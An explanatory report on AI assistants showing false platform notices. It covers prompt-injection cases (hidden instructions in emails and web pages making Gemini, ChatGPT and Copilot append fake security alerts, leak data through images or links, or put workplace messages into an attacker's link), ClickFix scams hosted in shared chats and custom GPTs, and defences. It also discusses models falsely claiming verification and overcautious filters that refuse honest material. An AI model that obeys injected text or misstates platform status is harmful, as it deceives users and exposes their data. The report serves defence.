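# AI output that poses as the platform: false notices, deceptive links and leaking images in AI assistants

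## How an assistant displays its own messages and the model's text

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot is an application, usually a web page or phone app, built around a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The *interface chrome* is the menus, buttons, warnings and account messages that the company's own software draws in the application's window. *Model output* is whatever the model writes, including any headings, links, images or code that the window then displays. A *platform notice* is a message from the company running the service, such as a warning that a subscription has lapsed. A *false notice* is content that imitates a platform notice, or a false statement by the model about what the platform has done.

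Users cannot tell from the wording whether a message came from the company's software or from the model, because the model can write "Your session has expired" exactly as the software would. The messages differ in how they reach the screen, and the company controls most of that process.

### From the model's text to the screen

When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the application first assembles what the model will read. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes this input as a list of messages, each with a role: system for OpenAI, developer for whoever built the application, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's replies, and tool for the results of programs such as a web browser. The application sets each role, and the model has no way to do so. The company's software therefore has a reliable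 record of where each message came from before anything appears on screen. Users see only part of that record, typically their own messages, the model's replies and sometimes the messages to and from tools.

The company can already step in at this stage, before the model reads the page. Microsoft (2026) began doing so for email in July, when Defender for Office 365 started to quarantine messages that show strong signs of trying to manipulate AI assistants. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that filter malicious instructions out of emails and files before Gemini answers. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that such filters usually miss the more developed attacks, because detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

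The model then writes its summary as plain characters. Most assistants use *Markdown* for formatting. In this notation, a hash sign at the start of a line makes a heading, and a label in square brackets followed by an address in round ones makes a link. An image is written the same way, with an exclamation mark in front. The label and the address do not have to match, so a link can name one site and lead to another. Markdown has no effect until a program interprets it. Dartmouth's *Tips for Using the GPT-5 Family of Models* mentions that OpenAI's 2025 model left Markdown out by default because some developers' applications could not display it.

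The *renderer* is the software that interprets the Markdown. A parser turns the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, a *sanitiser* removes or disables dangerous elements, and the browser draws what remains. Safety depends heavily on settings that a builder may never have looked at, because Markdown can contain raw HTML, including code that would run inside the company's own page. The *Security* note for the parser markdown-it recommends leaving HTML off, which is the default, or adding a separate sanitiser. Another parser, league/commonmark, lets raw HTML through by default, according to TYPO3's *Rendering LLM Markdown server-side safely*, a guide for an open-source publishing system. The guide calls the parser's configuration "a security boundary" because a model can copy fragments of hostile text from its input into its answer.

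When an assistant streams an answer, displaying it a few words at a time, a sanitiser that checks each piece separately can miss an element split across two pieces. In Chrome's developer documentation, Nalpas (2026) therefore tells developers to treat all model output as untrusted and, at every update, to sanitise all the text received so far before displaying it.

A sanitiser of this kind leaves ordinary links and images alone, since they are legitimate parts of a page. A second set of rules controls which addresses they may point to. The *Security* page for Streamdown, a renderer for AI chat, describes both layers. By default, the second layer permits links to any site and images from any server. The page recommends much tighter lists of allowed addresses for AI-generated text, but the builder has to write them.

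Once the HTML is on the page, the browser requests any images immediately, but it opens a link only when the user clicks it. The company's software can still block a request at this point. OpenAI describes a mechanism called Safe Url, meant to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

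When a new attack appears, engineers can update the checks that run on the model's finished text more quickly than they can retrain a classifier or the model itself. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, classes URL sanitising and user confirmation as deterministic defences, which engineers can change through a configuration update.

### Why a browser can keep a strip of screen for itself

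Browser makers faced the problem of imitation long before chat assistants existed. A website can fill its page with anything, including a perfect picture of a browser warning. Browsers defend against this mostly by limiting where a page can draw. The page draws inside a rectangle that the browser assigns to it, and the browser itself draws the strip above, which contains the address bar. Eric Lawrence, who worked on Internet Explorer at Microsoft, explained the boundary between the two areas in *The Line of Death* (text/plain, 2017). Users should be safe if they trust what is above the line, but they shouldn't trust anything below it.

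Lawrence acknowledged that the line is unreliable. A site chooses its own icon and title, which appear above the line, and its owner can register a domain name that resembles a bank's. In full-screen mode the page covers the whole screen, and phones have so little room that they reserve no trustworthy pixels. A page can also display a picture of a whole browser window, including the address bar. In 2007 visitors from a large financial company gave Lawrence a colour print of such a picture, which nobody in their information security department had recognised as fake. Lawrence spotted it only because the inner window had Windows XP styling and the outer one had Windows Vista styling.

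A chat window usually lacks even this imperfect line. An assistant that runs in a browser is itself a web page, so everything it displays falls in the area that the browser does not verify. The address bar correctly shows the company's domain whether a notice on the page is real or false. The company could draw its own boundary within the page, but the chat format makes this harder because everything arrives in one scrolling column. Engineers at Shopify, for example, built the company's Sidekick assistant to merge several streams and events into a single stream that appears piece by piece. This is good for speed, but it means that readers cannot infer an item's origin from its position.

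Security features can also place genuine platform notices in the answer area. When Gemini summarises an email thread that contains an unsafe link, Google's software replaces the address in the summary with the words "suspicious link removed". In other cases, it displays a yellow banner to tell the user that Gemini's response has been removed. The renderer can prevent a model from reproducing the banner's colour and shape, but a model could write "suspicious link removed" itself because the notice is plain text.

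Email offers a close precedent. Outlook.com used to show the notice "This message is from a trusted sender" in the same area as the message itself, and Lawrence recounts that phishers began putting their own copies of the notice at the top of fraudulent mail. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, a guide for developers of Chrome and related browsers, warns against mixing trustworthy and untrustworthy content in this way. It also reports that users do not understand the line of death well, and that they rely less on position than on familiarity and visual cues such as logos. Reserving an area for the platform's own messages would therefore help a chat interface, but probably less than its designers hope.

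### The trusted path

The browser's strip is based on an older idea from operating systems. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book, set requirements for judging the security of computer systems. One was a *trusted path*, a direct connection between the user and the part of the system that enforces security. *Method for executing trusted-path commands* (2005), a patent application that explains the term, notes that the Orange Book required such a path in class B2, the third-highest of its seven classes, and above. The path was required because a system generally cannot guarantee that what untrusted programs display is accurate. A malicious program that displayed the audit log, for example, could leave out its own activity.

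Under the current definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, only the user or the system's security functions can activate a *trusted path*, and untrusted software cannot imitate it. The familiar example is Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows, which always brings up the system's own screen. Ye, Smith and Anthony applied the concept to the web in *Trusted Paths for Browsers* (2005). They argued that if a hostile server can fake the padlock icon that marks a secure connection, the user will misjudge the site however sound the cryptography is.

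A platform notice set as ordinary text in the answer column fails this standard because the model can output the same text. A message on an account page that the user opens from the menu comes much closer to meeting it, provided that model output can't appear on that page or include a fake link to it. Chromium's guidance similarly suggests sending people to Settings to make a choice instead of inventing a new kind of prompt. This approach is less convenient, and Lawrence observed that secure gestures tend to confuse users and that designers often remove them later.

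### Indirect prompt injection

Hostile material often enters an answer through text that the user never wrote. In *indirect prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and a model that reads the material follows them as if they came from its user. Microsoft (2025) describes this as the model misinterpreting data as instructions. In a mild example from the Model Spec, a web page asks any visiting language model to include in its reply a link labelled "Read more" to an address the page supplies. A model that complies gives its user a link that they did not ask for and that the assistant appears to endorse. Under the spec, the model should leave the link out, since text from tools and quotations carries no authority by default. But models learn this ranking in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the spec. The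 problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), screenshots, files and tool output enter a single context "with no record of origin". OpenAI reports that one emailed attack on ChatGPT from 2025 worked half the time in testing when the user made a particular request. Gavish writes that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from, and Microsoft's guidance tells builders to assume that injection is inevitable and to contain its effects.

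### Three sources of false notices and two kinds of harm

Many false notices come from injection, but outsiders' text can also get into an answer when a model merely repeats what it has read. The Hacker News reported in May 2026 on a flaw in ChatGPT that the company Permiso Security had found and named ChatGPhish. When ChatGPT summarised a malicious page, the attacker's links and images appeared live in the answer, and fake security alerts could appear too.

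Other false notices come from content that users publish on the platform. OpenAI, for instance, lets people build chatbots, called custom GPTs, inside ChatGPT. The builder's instructions shape every reply, so text scripted by a stranger can appear under OpenAI's name. The Model Spec notes that users may not know the instructions exist.

A model can also make false statements about the platform when no outsider has added text to its input. It can't see account records or support queues unless the application gives it access, but it can still write a fluent confirmation that a report has gone through. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), models declared a user "Verified" although no verifier existed.

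A false notice does harm only if the reader believes it and then clicks, types a password or runs a command. Chromium's guidance makes the same point about fake permission prompts on websites, which grant no permission by themselves. Displaying an answer can also leak data, even if the reader makes no mistake. To display an image, the browser must request it from the server that holds it, and the request carries information. In ChatGPhish, the request revealed the reader's internet address, the type of browser and the referring page. An image's address can also carry private text.

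| Source of the false notice | Harm | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' content that the model repeats | Deception; leaks through images and links | The company running the assistant, by filtering input and restricting what the renderer loads; the model's developer, by training |
| Content that users publish on the platform | Deception, with the platform's name behind it; leaks if the content can contact outside servers | The platform, through its publishing rules and the way it frames such content |
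| False statements by the model about the platform | Deception | The model's developer, by training; the company, by showing the true status in the interface chrome |

Of the two harms, the leak is easier to stop with a fixed rule. Google's sanitiser blocks external images from rendering in Gemini, so they can't leak data whatever the model writes. No comparable rule exists for misleading sentences. A filter that deleted everything resembling an account warning would also delete an honest answer to a user who asks whether a warning they received by email is real.

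## Checking summaries of emails and web pages for planted security alerts

People ask for summaries to avoid reading the original, and an outsider can exploit this. In an inbox, a stranger's warning about a stolen password appears under the stranger's name and address, sometimes next to a caution from the mail program. When an assistant summarises the message, the model rewrites the warning in its own neutral style and may leave out who sent it. The application then shows the summary in a panel with Google's or Microsoft's name on it.

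Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, a March 2026 investigation of Microsoft Copilot, calls this effect "trust transfer". It argues that users have learned to distrust emails but not the assistant's summaries of them. This seems right but rests on the researchers' judgement. Neither Permiso nor 0DIN, which published a similar attack on Gemini in 2025, reported testing whether users believed the planted alerts.

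### A false password warning in Gmail

Outside researchers report flaws in AI products through 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack that one of these researchers demonstrated on Gemini for Workspace, the version of Google's assistant that works inside Gmail and Docs.

The attacker writes an ordinary email and uses formatting to hide a passage in it. The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has little to catch. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini receives the email's underlying code, including the hidden passage, which imitates an order from an administrator. Gemini summarises the email and then adds the attacker's words, a warning about a compromised Gmail password with a phone number to call. A user who goes back to the email won't find the warning there, so it looks even more like Google added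 it.

Figueroa rated the social impact as moderate. A spammer could send such emails in bulk, but each victim would have to request a summary and act on it. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reports that the attack also worked when the publication Information Age tried it with a link instead of a phone number.

Google responded by citing its general defences. According to Tom's Guide, a spokesperson said the company was still putting some of them in place. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) lists two of them: Google keeps updating its catalogue of malicious prompts, and Gemini removes suspicious links from summaries. Removing links would not have affected the original demonstration, which used only a phone number. Knutsson (2025) reported in *Google AI email summaries can be hacked to hide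 phishing attacks* that in August a spokesperson described continued training against such attacks. Google did not say in any of these replies that the demonstrated email had stopped working.

Johnivan (2025), in *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries*, reported in July that Google, the original researcher and 0DIN knew of no verified case of the technique being used in a real attack. Google told Knutsson the same a month later.

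Less direct evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Google's researchers searched archived copies of public websites for injected instructions and found 32% more malicious attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025, but few advanced ones, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. That search did not cover email. Writing for the security company Sublime, Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections they had seen in real emails tried to convince AI security tools that the message was harmless. Attackers are therefore writing email text for models to read, but mostly to get past security filters. As far as the public evidence shows, planted alerts in summaries have appeared only in demonstrations.

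### ChatGPhish and the dispute over it

Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, applied the same idea to web pages. Firefox lets a user send the current page to ChatGPT for a summary. Permiso's researchers added instructions to the README, or description page, of a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. ChatGPT summarised the project normally, then immediately added a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a live link to the researchers' site.

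In another version, the notice contained a QR code, which is harder to defend against because the user scans it with a phone. A desktop browser can show a link's address when the user hovers over it, and a password manager can refuse to fill in a password on the wrong site, but neither protection applies once the phone opens the address. The researchers could also record each time ChatGPT displayed the answer, because it loaded the image automatically. They got the same results with a page on their own server, so the attack does not depend on GitHub. They do not consider Firefox at fault.

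Permiso first reported the flaw on 29 April through Bugcrowd, the service OpenAI uses to receive such reports. The next day OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible", saying it lacked the details needed to repeat the attack. Permiso sent a fuller version with screenshots on 1 May. That report was first labelled "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of an issue someone else had already reported. Permiso followed up on 7 May about the wider impact and published three weeks later.

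Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) appeared on 1 June with a promise to add any comment from OpenAI, but included none as of 25 June. The Hacker News also published no reply from OpenAI, and Permiso's timeline mentions no fix.

OpenAI's response is therefore known only through Permiso. The label "duplicate" suggests that OpenAI already had a report of the same behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the company considered it a security flaw or planned to change it.

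The severity is also debatable. The title of Permiso's first report mentioned cross-site scripting, which means running an attacker's code inside someone else's web page. The revised title dropped the term, and the published research shows no such code running. The leaked data did not include the conversation. The evidence suggests that the phishing problem is serious and the tracking problem is fairly minor.

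Permiso blames the renderer, which displayed a third party's images and clickable links in the answer without marking their source. One could equally blame the model for following instructions in a web page. OpenAI's Safe Url check might not stop the link, because a plain link to a fake login page contains no data from the conversation.

Microsoft handled a similar report very differently. Permiso told the company in January 2026 that planted text in an email could make Copilot's summary end with a false security alert. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days, finished releasing its fixes on 11 March and listed the flaw as CVE-2026-26133 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The difference may partly reflect the companies, but the Copilot report also showed a worse outcome. In some tests, Copilot looked up the user's recent workplace messages and put material from them in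 the attacker's link, so clicking it could have sent that material out.

### Google's filters and warnings

Google has published more than most companies about how Gemini handles suspicious material before and after summarising it. According to Google, Gemini blocks the response when classifiers find malicious instructions in all the material. If only some of the material contains them, Gemini leaves that part out and answers from the rest. The application also surrounds the material with reminders to the model to do what the user asked and ignore any other instructions. It uses Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, to decide which links to remove from a summary.

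The yellow banner shown when a response is removed includes a "Learn more" link to a help page. According to Google's page for Workspace, Gemini may warn users about risky content, use only part of it or decline to summarise an email. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* gives almost the same account for the standalone app, and also advises users to be careful with publicly shared chats and small web apps from people they don't know.

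Neither help page mentions that a summary might contain a false warning. A user who has read that Gemini issues security warnings may have more reason to believe a planted one. A builder who copies Google's system could easily fix this by explaining on the help page where genuine warnings appear and what they never include, such as a request for a phone call.

### Removing hidden text before the model reads it

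Figueroa's main recommendation to providers is to strip invisible text before it reaches the model. This would have stopped the Gemini demonstration, and users would lose little, since a summary should normally cover what they could have read themselves.

Deciding which text counts as invisible is difficult. Figueroa advises companies to neutralise formatting that shrinks text to nothing, makes it transparent or colours it white. But white text is readable on a dark banner, so a rule that removes all white text would delete some legitimate headings. A more accurate filter would work out how the whole message looks on screen, which takes more computing and engineering.

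Attackers can also hide text without using formatting. Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters from Unicode, the standard that gives every letter and symbol a number. Prompt injection researchers had popularised these characters for hiding instructions from people. The phishers put them inside words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognise the words. Microsoft's detections rose sharply on 9 February and stayed high on weekdays for about three months. A builder should therefore remove such characters before running any other check.

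Cleaning a message's text does not remove words inside an image. The Hacker News mentions Cisco research in which images that looked like noise to a text-recognition filter still carried instructions that a model could read.

An attacker may not need to hide the instructions. Permiso's were at the end of a README, and someone who has asked for a summary is unlikely to scroll that far. Removing hidden text is a worthwhile first step, but it would miss an alert planted in visible text.

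### Refusing suspicious content

A classifier can catch visible instructions as well as hidden ones. In Permiso's tests, Copilot refused to summarise a short email with an obvious planted instruction. When the researchers added ordinary business text around the instruction, Copilot sometimes ignored it and sometimes reproduced the planted text at the end of a normal summary. Real emails look more like the longer version, so a reviewer who tests only the short one will overestimate the defence.

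Attackers can also adjust their wording until an attack succeeds. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that, in tests of defences for Gemini 2.0, attackers who adapted to the defence raised their success rate in 16 of 24 cases. Google responded by training Gemini 2.5 on attacks that an automated system kept generating.

The programmer Simon Willison argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker will search for the remaining 1% and needs only one success to steal private data. The argument is strongest for data theft. A false alert works only if the reader believes it, so a filter that forces scammers to use clumsier wording could prevent some harm. But a scammer who finds one version that works can send it to millions of people, so a filter shouldn't be the only defence.

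Refusing to summarise suspicious text can also block honest material. When Google's researchers scanned the web, their early results were full of harmless examples from research papers, educational posts and security articles. A classifier that judges by wording alone would probably block a summary of Figueroa's article, because the article quotes the attack. Security staff would be the most likely to notice, since they have good reason to read such articles.

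Website owners could also exploit an overcautious filter. Some sites in Google's scan told visiting AI systems that the content was dangerous, just to keep them away. An assistant that refused every such page would do what the owner wanted instead of helping the user.

Leaving out only the suspicious part is usually better than refusing to summarize anything, especially in a long email thread. The application should then identify the message it left out. Otherwise the user may think the summary is complete and miss a reply that changed a deadline.

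### Stripping links and phone numbers

Removing links, QR codes and phone numbers from summaries limits the damage from a planted alert, even when every earlier check has failed. Without them, a worried user will probably open the real account page, which is harmless.

The software can do this selectively or completely. Google's Safe Browsing check is selective, so legitimate links remain, but a scammer's newly registered site may not be on any list of dangerous addresses yet. Phone numbers are a bigger gap. The Gemini demonstration relied on a phone number, but Google's published account describes no similar check for them. Blocking images from outside servers stops the kind of QR code that Permiso demonstrated.

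Removing every contact detail and link is safer but makes summaries less useful. A customer who asks for a summary of a plumber's email probably wants the plumber's number, and someone summarising a meeting invitation wants the link to join. A reasonable compromise is to replace each contact detail or link with a button that opens the original message at the right place. The reader then sees the detail where the sender wrote it, under the sender's name. If it came from hidden text, the reader won't see it in the original, which is a useful warning.

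This compromise adds an extra click every time, which is a small inconvenience in email but a larger one in web research, where people often ask because they want links. The question of which links an assistant should allow in general extends beyond summaries.

### Blocking alert-like wording

Figueroa also suggests scanning finished summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, and flagging or suppressing any matches. Scanning for urgent language is the most direct defense against planted alerts, but it fails on the most important messages.

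Suppose a bank emails a customer about a sign-in from a new device. A correct summary has to mention the sign-in. A filter that suppresses alert-like wording would remove that mention, and the customer might not learn of a real break-in until much later.

Genuine security alerts in summaries would far outnumber planted ones. Suppose an assistant writes a million summaries, of which 5,000 cover genuine security emails and 50 contain a planted alert. A filter that removes nine out of ten alerts, whatever their source, would delete 4,500 genuine alerts and 45 planted ones. The true proportions are unknown, but genuine security emails are common, and nobody has yet confirmed a planted alert of this type in real use.

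Attackers can also get past filters that check wording. According to The Hacker News, researchers bypassed the input and output filters on Apple's on-device model, partly by using a Unicode character that reverses the direction of text. Apple fixed the problem in iOS 26.4.

Flagging a security alert is better than suppressing it, because the user still sees the warning. But users would soon learn to ignore a flag that appeared on every security email. The filter needs information that the wording doesn't contain, above all who sent the message, because a scammer can copy a bank's alert word for word, with no hidden text and no instructions to the model. An accurate summary of the copy will read exactly like a summary of the original.

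The mail program often has the sender's address, the results of the usual checks against forgery, and a record of whether its own filters flagged the message as suspicious. The application can display these facts beside the summary. It should do this itself rather than rely on the model, because planted text might lead the model to leave them out. If an email's sender claims to be the company that runs the assistant, the application can also direct the user to the account's security page, where a genuine alert should appear too.

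### Testing the filters

Gavish writes that Google's engineers measure a new defence by running simulated attacks against Gmail, Docs and other applications with the defence switched on and then off, and comparing the results. The article gives no success rates, so outsiders can't judge how well the defences work, but the method is easy to copy.

A reviewer should add honest messages to the attacks, because a filter that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Even a small test set can expose the failures described above:

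| Test message | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Genuine email about a new sign-in | The summary reports the sign-in, and the application shows the sender |
| Ordinary email with a hidden false alert | The summary covers only the visible text |
| Web page with a false alert in plain view | The summary leaves the alert out or attributes it to the page, with no live link |
| Phishing email with no hidden text | The summary attributes the claim to the sender, and the mail program's caution appears beside it |
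| Security article that quotes an attack | The summary explains the attack, and the model doesn't carry it out |
| Email whose main point is a phone number | The summary gives the number or leads to it in the original |

The reviewer should test each message in every place where the product offers summaries, and several times in each, because a model's answers vary. Permiso tried Copilot through Outlook's "Summarize" button, the chat pane beside the inbox, and Teams, Microsoft's workplace messaging app. The chat pane was usually the most cautious and Teams the most likely to reproduce the planted text, and a user who gets a refusal in Outlook can ask again in Teams.

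## Controlling pages and chatbots that users publish on the platform's own domain

ChatGPT and Claude let users publish content under chatgpt.com or claude.ai. A user can make a conversation public, build a custom GPT that strangers can open, or share a small web page that the model has coded, which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls an *artifact*. A scammer who uses these features doesn't need to hide instructions in an email, because the scammer is the user and can instruct the model directly.

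### What a genuine address proves

The address bar only identifies the company whose servers sent a page, and on a site that publishes its users' work, that company often didn't write the page. People learn to spot phishing by checking the address, but that works only if the scammer has to use a misspelled or lookalike domain.

Security software has the same difficulty. In *LLMShare*, a report for the browser security company Push Security, Maharaj (2026) points out that reputation services and web filters rate chatgpt.com and claude.ai as trusted. The rating is reasonable because both are legitimate services, and a firm that blocked either domain would lose access to the assistant.

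Scammers have long abused other hosting services in this way. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* lists malicious documents in Dropbox, phishing in Google Docs and malware in comments on GitHub. The problem is worse on an assistant's site because a page on chatgpt.com about installing ChatGPT, written in ChatGPT's usual style, looks to visitors like OpenAI's own help, while a stranger's Google Doc still looks like a document.

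### ClickFix

Many of these pages lead to *ClickFix*, a scam that shows visitors a made-up problem and offers a command to fix it. Visitors copy the command and paste it into a system window, such as Terminal on a Mac, which installs the attacker's software. *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* (Palmer, 2026) explains that the technique often gets past a computer's protections because the victims run the command themselves. Microsoft (2025) observed its use growing over the previous year. In 2025, it accounted for 47% of the cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts dealt with how an attacker first got into a system, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026).

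In some versions of the scam, which Maharaj calls InstallFix, the command supposedly installs something the visitor wants instead of fixing an invented problem. These versions are harder to warn against. The security company Huntress, which investigated several of the campaigns below, gives users the sound advice that no legitimate website will ask them to paste a command to prove they are human. Zorz (2026), in *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT*, extends this to any website and any "fix", which goes too far because users install many genuine developer tools by pasting a command. Maharaj argues that AI tools have made pasting commands normal among people who can't tell a safe command from a dangerous one.

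### Shared chats that pose as instructions

In 2025, people who searched Google for OpenAI's new Atlas browser could see a paid ad that led to chatgpt.com. The page was a shared conversation containing an installation guide, whose one command installed a program that steals passwords and files. According to Kaspersky, the attackers had prompted ChatGPT to write the guide and then cleaned up the earlier part of the conversation. A line above the chat labeled it "a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous". The label was accurate, but only readers who already knew about chat sharing would understand that a stranger was responsible for the guide.

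Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a similar case from that December, in which a Mac user searched for ways to free up disk space. Shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations ranked near the top of the results, and both recommended commands that installed the same kind of malware.

Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows what was probably a single operator from 8 April to 14 June 2026. The operator first put fake download pages on GitLab Pages, a free hosting service, under names that resembled Claude, Codex and other developer tools. On 6 May, the operator began publishing the ClickFix instructions as shared Claude chats and buying Google ads that linked directly to them. From 21 May, all the activity that Trend Micro saw was on claude.ai.

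Many of these chats posed as guides from Apple Support. Claude's interface labeled some of them "Shared by Apple Support", probably because the attacker had entered "Apple Support" as the account's display name. This is worse than a false notice inside the chat, because a careful reader would look at the interface around the chat to find out who wrote the page.

### Pages and chatbots that pose as the company

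The LLMShare campaign, which Push Security reported on 29 May, used a false outage notice rather than a command. ChatGPT can display a web page from code it has written, and the attackers used this feature to publish the notice at a chatgpt.com address. Visitors read that heavy traffic had made the website unavailable and that they should download the desktop app. The button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on an unrelated domain, which showed automated scanners a harmless company site instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* adds that nobody had established exactly what the download did, although researchers suspected a password stealer.

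Two real buttons above the notice, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT", revealed that it was false. The buttons are for adapting other users' pages, and a visitor who has never used the feature has no reason to see them as a warning. The pretext seems to have stayed in use. ThreatCluster's *Malicious Use of ChatGPT Links to Distribute NetSupport RAT* (2026), a weaker source because it summarizes press reports, describes a "high traffic" notice in a shared ChatGPT link in September, this time leading to ClickFix.

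In July someone published a Claude artifact that imitated the Claude desktop app's download page. People who searched for the app on Bing arrived at a real claude.ai address. The download button then sent them to another domain and a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer. Huntress counted more than 29 affected organisations. TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* reports that the page had over 7,000 views before Anthropic removed it.

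Like every public artifact, this one carried the notice "Content is user-generated and unverified". The notice clearly wasn't enough, but the case doesn't prove it useless, because nobody knows how many visitors it put off. The wording is also weak, since it leaves out that Anthropic didn't make the page. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, that the author's signed-in colleagues see the author's name, while outsiders see the notice instead. Hiding the name from outsiders is defensible after "Apple Support", because an unverified name can mislead more than no name.

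The September campaign used a chatbot named "Plus 5.6". According to Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing*, the attackers chose the name to sound like an official OpenAI model. Some victims reached the bot through a sponsored Google result for "chatgpt". Whatever they typed, it replied with much the same "Service Availability Notice" and a link to a "backup domain". The link opened a Google Sites page that imitated a check by the web security company Cloudflare and asked victims to paste a command. OpenAI removed the bot on 25 September after Huntress reported it, and two days later the researchers found another from the same campaign. When Zorz checked the second bot, it was still online but no longer led to the scam.

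Huntress responded to at least 40 incidents involving that Google Sites domain and confirmed that two of them had begun with a custom GPT. The other 38 or more may have started elsewhere. Palmer's report describes the 40 incidents as infections, and TechRadar does the same with the organisations in the July case. Trend Micro's summary mentions more than 2,000 victims, but its breakdown counts visits to the pages, which would include people who read the instructions and left. Push Security saw LLMShare at several customers but gave no number. These security companies all sell protection against such attacks and count mainly what their own systems detect, so their figures show that the campaigns reached real people but not how many. For comparison, Sophos, another security company, tagged 86 of its cases for AI involvement in the year to June 2026 and confirmed that 34 involved attackers using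 or abusing AI.

### An official account that repeats a scammer's link

An official account can lend authority, just as a domain can. Grok, the assistant on the social network X, answers users' questions publicly from an official account. In September 2025 Nati Tal of the security company Guardio described how scammers exploited this, as The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) reported. X did not allow links in promoted posts, so the scammers promoted a video and put their link in the small "From:" field below it, which X apparently didn't scan. Then they asked Grok where the video came from.

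Grok replied with the link beneath a post X was showing to a huge audience, so the link now came from an account X trusted. Guardio found hundreds of accounts doing this, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts. They typically kept going for several days before X suspended them. ForkLog reported that Tal told X about the problem.

The field did contain that link, so Grok's answer was correct, and training a model to be more truthful would not have helped. X had a rule for advertisers but didn't apply it to its own assistant. An operator whose assistant posts in public should check the assistant's links at least as strictly as it checks anyone else's, or have the assistant name a source without making it clickable.

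### Putting user content on a separate domain

An operator could publish users' work under a different domain from the product. OpenAI puts shared links on chatgpt.com, according to its *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, and the LLMShare page and "Plus 5.6" appeared there too. Pluto Security found that each of Anthropic's artifacts runs in a sandboxed frame with its own address on a second domain. This cuts the artifact's code off from the visitor's account, but the address bar still shows Anthropic's own domain, claude.ai.

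If the second domain were the visible one, an ad for "ChatGPT" would no longer display chatgpt.com, and a company could block strangers' pages without blocking the assistant. GitLab already does this by hosting users' sites at gitlab.io. Trend Micro's figures show how little this can achieve by itself, since the unfamiliar domain didn't keep people away. The operator used 92 gitlab.io addresses, and the campaign drew 1,899 recorded visits in the four weeks before it moved to claude.ai. The two later waves, almost all on claude.ai, drew 631. The comparison is rough, because the operator may have spent less on ads for the later waves.

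GitLab's users could also choose the first part of the address, so the operator filled it with product names. A random string would be safer. Even then, a separate domain would probably help companies' web filters more than it helps individuals who read addresses.

### Names that sound official

A ban on product names in chatbot titles would miss "Plus 5.6", which contains neither "ChatGPT" nor "OpenAI". To catch it, the filter would have to block the names of subscription plans and anything that looks like a version number, which would also block legitimate titles such as "Grammar Plus" or a tutor for version 3.12 of a programming language. A more workable rule would require a person to approve names that resemble a current plan or model. Display names need the same review, since hardly anyone outside Apple has a good reason to publish as "Apple Support".

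Anthropic also has a broader rule against impersonation. The instructions that Claude receives in Claude Code, as quoted by Pluto Security, tell it never to publish pages that imitate a real person or organisation, including its name, branding or domain. The rule applies even when a user supplies the page and says it is only a prop. Pluto found that the rule exists only as an instruction to the model, and that the server doesn't check whether the model obeyed. Pluto reports that the model usually obeys. Claude's ordinary chat keeps its artifact rules on the server, where outsiders can't read them.

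OpenAI removed "Plus 5.6" once it had a report, so whatever checks it ran beforehand had let the bot through.

### Review before publication

Huntress writes that Anthropic doesn't vet public artifacts beyond attaching the standard notice. However, Anthropic's help page *Share artifacts* says that an artifact with an uploaded file can't be shared through a public link until the file passes a check. The page also tells people to open artifacts only from people they trust, with the same caution they would use for a file from an unknown sender. The victims in July couldn't have followed this advice, because they didn't know they were opening an artifact.

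The operator can't read every page before it goes live, so it needs signs that separate scams from ordinary use, which is mostly people sharing a chat with a friend or colleague. Trend Micro recommends looking for shared chats that contain terminal commands or download instructions and receive visitors from paid ads. The ads are the most useful sign, because few people pay to advertise a conversation. In Trend Micro's case, visitors arrived with Google's advertising tags in the address, so the platform could have seen the paid clicks in its own records. It could suspend such a page until an employee has reviewed it. A small business that advertises its own custom GPT would also have to wait for review, but that seems a minor drawback.

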